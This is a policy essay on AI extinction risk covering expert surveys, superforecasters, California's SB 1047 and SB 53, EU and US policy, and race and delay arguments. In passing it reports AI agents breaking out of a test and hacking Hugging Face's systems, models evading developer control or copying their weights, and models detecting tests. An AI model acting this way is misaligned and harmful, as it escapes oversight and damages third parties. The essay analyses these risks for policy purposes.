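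Some of the confusion is therefore about which year a writer has in mind, but the wording of the question matters too. Grace (2022) reported a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction from AI in general and 10 per cent for extinction because people failed to control it. This looks impossible, since the first event includes the second. Grace explains that different people answered the two questions and that the median lay close to the dividing line between 5 and 10. The same thing happened in the 2023 survey, where three of four similar questions had a median of 5 per cent and the other had 10, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

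People like round numbers, so answers cluster at 5 and 10 per cent, and the median can jump from one to the other when few people change their minds. Suppose that, out of 101 researchers, 50 answer 10 per cent or more and the other 51 answer 5 per cent or less, with at least one answering exactly 5. The median is 5. If one person moves from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10, although opinion has hardly changed. Something similar probably happened in the real surveys. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. In 2024 the share was 51 per cent across the three versions combined. The rise in the mean is a better measure of how far opinion moved.

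People have since begun to quote "10 per cent" for a much more alarming claim. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. A researcher who answered 10 per cent to that question might think the danger over the next ten years is very small.

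Non-response is the more serious weakness. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. If 10 per cent of researchers reply and 51 per cent of those put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the known worriers make up about 5 per cent of everyone invited, and the true share could in theory be anything from 5 to 95 per cent. Neither extreme is believable, and the bias could go either way. Grace and colleagues think they heard from too few researchers at frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

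Self-selection can distort the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard on the subject. The median answer was already between 40 and 60 per cent before the event began.

In surveys, researchers have disagreed about the remedy. In 2024, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly and 29 per cent if it continued at its current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that a later survey had found more than half in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may have changed their minds after the events of 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do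 not measure a trend.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Being good at AI research does not make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, therefore brought 80 experts on various catastrophic risks together with 89 superforecasters for a tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and could revise their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations. It published the results in 2023, and the table compares them with those from AI Impacts.

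| Who answered | When | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power because of AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because people fail to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power because of AI, at any time | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% |
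| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts gave a 12 per cent chance of a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, while the superforecasters gave about 2 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. A later project brought a small number of worried and sceptical forecasters together for longer, and their views hardly converged either.

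Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, such as elections and wars, and they may be right to distrust specialists who spend their lives thinking about one danger. Their record on AI is less impressive. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Two systems did so in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the technology, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction, since a system can be good at mathematics without being dangerous, but a forecaster who expects slow progress will naturally expect less danger by 2100.

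The institute now runs a regular survey, LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as an attempt to map the views of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and the public. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports LEAP's April and May 2026 forecasts of when AI will be able to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming this happens this century. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on timing.

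In late spring the institute also asked about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives "nobody knows" as the best answer to whether AI will kill us all. The second-best answer it gives is "probably not", with odds that are still worryingly high.

### Whether policy can rest on such numbers

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. That leaves estimates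 based on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as feelings expressed as numbers.

They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not help much with very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.4 per cent chance and another gives it 3 per cent. If it does not happen, both look right. We would need hundreds of comparable cases to tell who was better, because even in a hundred the first forecaster would expect fewer than one disaster and the second only three.

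The surveys also support their view. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. When it asked the similar question of when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that too little was known to make an estimate.

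The usual reply is that a government that declines to act because the probability is unknown behaves exactly as it would if it thought the probability was low. Irving (2026), in the *Time* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. If he is right about when the answers will come, a government that waits for a reliable figure will get it too late to use it.

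How much the unreliability matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose inspections costing £1 billion would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing £1 trillion. They are worth the money if that chance is above 0.2 per cent, because half of 0.2 per cent of £1 trillion is £1 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should both support them. But if a halt to development would also halve the chance and cost £50 billion, it is worth the money only if the chance is above 10 per cent, so the two people should disagree about it.

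Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this for measures that require little sacrifice, since they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would still be useful if the risk were negligible. Their objection is strongest against measures that require a large sacrifice, such as Yudkowsky's worldwide halt. People who support such measures need to show that the risk is high, and they cannot use the surveys to do so.

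Low forecasts are no more reliable as an argument against regulation. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Richard Hanania concludes from the spread of answers that experts can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that some optimists may expect governments to regulate AI and so prevent the disaster. Quoting their low numbers as a reason not to regulate would then be circular. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, avoids some of this difficulty. The experts estimated harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These estimates are more useful to officials than a single probability of doom.

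### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics thought the warnings focused on the wrong dangers. Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, said the letter ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of biased text. They thought fantasies of apocalypse drew attention away from the companies responsible. When the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained that Sunak had concentrated on remote dangers and left out the people AI was already affecting.

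Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All then said how much various risks worried them.

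Reading the frightening headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that talk of extinction does not crowd out other concerns. Every group worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

AI researchers also seem able to hold both worries at once. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 83 per cent said that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, but a researcher can give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and still worry more often about something else.

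The experiment measured what members of the public felt shortly after reading a few headlines. People can worry about several risks at once, but ministers' time and research budgets are limited, so talk of extinction could still push other subjects off an official agenda. That did not happen in Biden's order, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as very large models. The unions had a better case about Bletchley, where Sunak had chosen to concentrate on frontier AI.

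### Britain after Bletchley

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the summit. It grew out of a taskforce his government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, and it hired researchers from leading AI companies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It is not a regulator, so companies decide whether to give it a model before release. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the companies at Bletchley had not yet done so. Later that year, the institute and its new American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

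In February 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's the previous summer, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who feared that present harms would be neglected could cite this change, although ministers gave security, not extinction, as their reason. The institute continued its research on loss of human control over AI.

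The other lasting result of Bletchley was a series of reports by Bengio's panel of experts. The panel published an interim report in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports make no policy recommendations, which is partly why governments that disagree about policy can use them as a common account of the evidence.

Legislation has been slower. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a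 comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

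## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the laws that followed

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed binding rules for frontier AI, as Britain's new government was promising to do. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the measure, Senate Bill 1047, that February. An encyclopaedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, records the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called an amended version a strong framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Unlike the measures of 2023, SB 1047 would have let a court punish a company for carelessness about that danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

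### What SB 1047 required

The duties in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied only to models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations (the figure in Biden's order) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model would have become responsible for its own version.

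The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity were included too. The clause on limited oversight comes closest to runaway AI. Under it, a court would compare the model's conduct with a person's and would not have to decide whether a machine has a will, the question on which Samuel had based his reply.

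Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and how it would address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous one. That last requirement faintly resembles Good's idea of a machine that designs its successor. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

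Norbert Wiener had pointed out that an off switch is little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to write down in advance when they would shut a model down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that the shutdown duty covered only models that companies directly control. That limit protected developers who let the public download their models, since they could hardly switch off copies on other people's computers. It also left out the worst case, a model that has copied itself to a server its developer cannot reach. The developer would have had to report the escape but could not have shut down the copy.

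The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The court could also have awarded damages. Developers would have been liable for failing to take reasonable care, so a disaster alone would not have proved that a company had broken the law.

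### The veto and the replies to it

Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored it together with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual move on a state bill.

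In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. On the four tests, he had noticed the warning and accepted it, but he thought the bill was the wrong way to act on it.

He vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". Supporters could reply that this was a reason to cover more models rather than veto the bill, and that from 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year. That reply is only partly convincing, because the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. If AI methods improve about threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate,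 a developer could match a $100 million model two years later for about $11 million, and the law would not have covered the new model.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, applying the same strict standards to a large system doing basic tasks as to one making critical decisions. He was right that the setting matters most for errors in medicine or hiring. But a model can get out of control while its developer is still training or testing it, and a law about deployment would not apply at that stage.

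Many academics worried mainly about the bill's effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that August that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, and that fear of a shutdown would discourage people from building on them. The limit on the shutdown duty answered her point about shutdowns, and the bill also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee it. Her point about responsibility was harder to answer, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, and a company that has published its weights cannot recall them when someone strips out the safeguards. The duty would therefore have burdened developers of open models more than developers of closed ones, though supporters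 could say this was why a company should check its model before publishing it.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This argument has the usual weaknesses of an appeal to expert testimony. Wiener made a stronger point when he complained that the governor wanted the bill to go further and also thought it went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". If so, only modest evidence was needed to justify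 them.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Newsom and the senator agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but disagreed about who must produce evidence first. Newsom thought the state needed evidence of a danger before it imposed duties on developers, whereas the bill would have required developers to look for the danger before they built or released a model.

A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a furniture maker can sell a chair without approval but has to pay damages if it collapses. SB 1047 fell between these two approaches. Developers would have had to investigate the safety of their models, but they would not have needed a licence, and the attorney general would still have had to prove in court that a company had been careless.

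The best argument for this arrangement is that developers have the models, the test results and the staff who understand them. Officials can hardly prove that a model is dangerous without access to it, and conclusive proof of a loss-of-control risk might come only from the disaster itself.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a disaster. Testers find only the problems they think to look for, and some models can detect that they are being tested. A law requiring proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban, even if legislators didn't intend one. SB 1047 instead required reasonable care, which a company can show. Newsom's position would have been stronger if he had said what evidence would be enough, because without such a standard a government can keep asking for more.

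*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's next law as a way out of this dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The state then checks their claims and uses the evidence to write better laws later. The idea came from an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto.

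### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and, for the fines, the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
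|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 calculations, with most duties limited to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Before training | Shutdown capability, security measures and a safety protocol | No equivalent duties |
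| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of training compute costs, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

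SB 53 has the same computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, and the legislature conceded in the text that smaller companies' models might one day need another law. Newsom could reasonably accept a crude threshold in a law with lighter duties, since wrongly including a model burdens its developer less, but the threshold cannot have been his decisive objection to the 2024 bill.

The new law is more explicit about runaway AI than the old bill. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. It might, without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might cause the harm by "evading the control of its frontier developer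 or user". Loss of control therefore counts only if it kills or injures enough people, or destroys enough property, in a single incident. A gradual, permanent loss of control that killed nobody would not count, although it would be an existential disaster.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and California again

SB 53 inspired similar laws in two other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations. In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 became the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on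 AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A federal law could still override state laws, although *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked bill that would displace only weaker state rules.

California returned to audits in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets standards for independent bodies that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law starting in 2029. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Yet Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce its liability. Nine days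 after signing the laws, Newsom issued an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and of requiring a government-verified "kill switch", a stronger version of the shutdown capability he had vetoed.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and low enough to include GPT-4 if outside estimates are right. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

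A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its definition of loss of control sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A European developer therefore has to look for loss of control itself, while a Californian one has to look for ways that loss of control could cause a very large disaster.

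### A model that escapes and causes $200 million of damage

Suppose that in March 2027, with these laws unchanged, a model evades its developer's control, breaks into other companies' computers and does $200 million of damage without hurting anyone. The model is large enough, and its developer rich enough, for all the laws to apply.

SB 53 applies to the company, but it probably does not have to report the incident. The damage is a fifth of the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. The company would still have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if the model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic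 risk. If the model simply used an unsecured route, the company need not report it. In either case, the company must follow its own published framework, including anything it says about responding to incidents.

SB 1047 would have treated the case differently. The damage would still have fallen short of critical harm, but the bill also required developers to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model had acted in ways no user requested. An escape on this scale would almost certainly have qualified, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it. If the developer had caused the escape by neglecting one of its duties, it could also have faced a fine and damages.

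New York requires a report within 72 hours if the incident meets the state's definition. In the European Union, serious harm to property is enough to require a report to the EU's AI Office, provided the developer sells the model in the EU and the damage occurs there. The EU's code of practice allows 15 days to report property damage, and five if the model copied its own weights out of the company. The auditors that Illinois requires might have found the weakness before the incident.

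In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. The bill's text supports him on reporting, but it is much harder to say whether its other duties would have prevented the attack.

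SB 53 is meant to gather evidence, but it lets developers keep most small incidents private, and those are the ones a government can learn from before a large one happens. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

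California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition when he sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation and a court order that would make the company monitor its models and secure its testing environments.

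## The Paris summit of 2025 and the case against precaution

While California was working towards SB 53, the federal government was moving away from AI regulation. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 measures he cancelled. It criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but gives no separate reason for revoking the AI order.

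The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) said Biden's requirements were "unnecessarily burdensome" and threatened American technological leadership. A new order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made "global AI dominance" national policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for it. Biden's order had so far placed only a light burden on developers, and Trump's officials objected more to the regulation they thought it would lead to. Their plan later said it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

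### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments on 11 February at the Paris summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, a transcript from Roll Call. He argued that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Near the end he added that he was not abandoning all concerns about safety, "but focus matters".

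The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of the precautionary principle. Under this principle, a government restricts a technology until someone shows that it is safe enough. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people build what they like until someone shows that it does harm. The difference matters most when the harm would be irreversible.

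Vance did not discuss that kind of harm. He closed by describing a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison is fair for misuse but leaves out runaway AI, because a sabre can't act without a person using it.

In May, Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue.

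### Who declined to sign, and why

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that their reasons were very different. The Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

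China was among the 61 countries and regional blocs that signed. According to the German broadcaster DW, they called for AI that was, among other things, "safe, secure and trustworthy". They agreed on a platform for public-interest AI and a network to study AI's effects on jobs, but they set no limits on what companies could build, so the signatures are poor evidence of who took runaway AI seriously.

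Like Vance, Emmanuel Macron, the host, had lost interest in the subject. He had renamed the event from a safety summit to an "action" summit, and he used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment in France. Researchers at side events discussed loss of control over AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### The renamed institute, the Action Plan and the states

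On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

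MacKenzie quotes the view, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a deeper change, from reducing long-term risks to winning a competition. Both views are partly right. Testing continued, but the word "demonstrable" puts the risk of losing control at a disadvantage, because researchers can show that a model helps someone write malicious code long before they can show that it would escape permanently. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence had raised the same difficulty a year earlier.

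In July the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. It tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding how much money to give that state. But it also promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", and includes sections on making AI easier to interpret and control and on evaluating national security risks in frontier models. In effect, the plan kept the research and voluntary testing from the earlier response but dropped the duties.

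Congress was less willing to stop the states. Trump's allies had tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill and to tie broadband funding to it. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the defeat followed protests from supporters of states' rights and children's online safety. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 still came into force three weeks later.

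India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States signed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries, but it was voluntary and committed them to no particular safeguard. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation and had signed the Action Plan, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

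### If one country stops, another will build it

Someone can accept that runaway AI is possible and still think the administration was right, partly because restraint by a single country may achieve nothing. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the world would get the same machine a little later, and the United States would have no say in how it was built. Good had reached a similar conclusion in 1998, but it led him to despair of controlling such machines, not to recommend a race to build them.

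A simple example shows how far this argument holds. Suppose each of two countries values a safe victory in the race at 100, a safe victory by its rival at 20 and a loss of control at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 60 to each before accounting for the risk of losing control. Assume that this risk is 10 per cent if they rush and 5 per cent if they go slowly.

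If both countries rush, each can expect 54 (90 per cent of 60). If both go slowly, each can expect 57, so both would gain from an agreement. But a country that breaks the agreement by rushing wins for certain and can expect 90, while a country that slows down alone can expect only 18. Each therefore has a reason to cheat and to fear that the other will.

Suppose that rushing carries a 50 per cent risk. A country that cheats can expect only 50, less than the 57 it gets by keeping its word. Neither country wants to break the agreement as long as it believes the other is keeping it, although slowing down alone is still a mistake. The race argument is therefore a good argument against unilateral restraint at any level of risk. It works best against a treaty for people who already think the danger is modest, and they cannot use it to persuade anyone who thinks the danger is large.

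The best reply, then, is to negotiate and verify. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in large data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. The Action Plan itself aims to enforce export controls on such chips more strictly, which makes sense only if governments can slow a rival down. China signed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris, and CSIS reports that it announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. None of this proves that China would accept inspections, but people who said "they will build it anyway" were predicting the outcome of a negotiation that had not yet taken place.

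### What delay costs

Precaution can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and AI might help researchers find treatments for some of the diseases that kill them. If frontier AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million avoidable deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent nearly every death, as some people expect of superintelligence, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 points.

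Nick Bostrom has made a version of this argument himself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die. He finds that if only the interests of living people count, it is often worth accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. He still sees a case for a short pause once the system exists but before people fully deploy it.

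The usual reply is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer wait, because those generations would lose little if a cure arrived ten years late but would never exist if humanity died out. The effect of a delay also depends on which systems it covers. A narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins can help find drugs but cannot run a company or write its own successor, and even the pause letter of 2023 would have allowed such work to continue. But Bostrom's argument shows that "better safe than sorry" does not settle the matter, because people who are ill now have no safe option.

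### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones examined the same trade-off for economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society can switch AI off at any time, which removes the danger but leaves consumption at the level it has reached.

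Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. Another year of AI adds g to consumption but puts v at risk with probability δ. It is worth having as long as g is greater than δ × v, which means v must be less than g ÷ δ, or 10 with Jones's numbers. He uses the value people place on avoiding risks to their lives to estimate that v is now about 6, so society should start using AI. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money, and society should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

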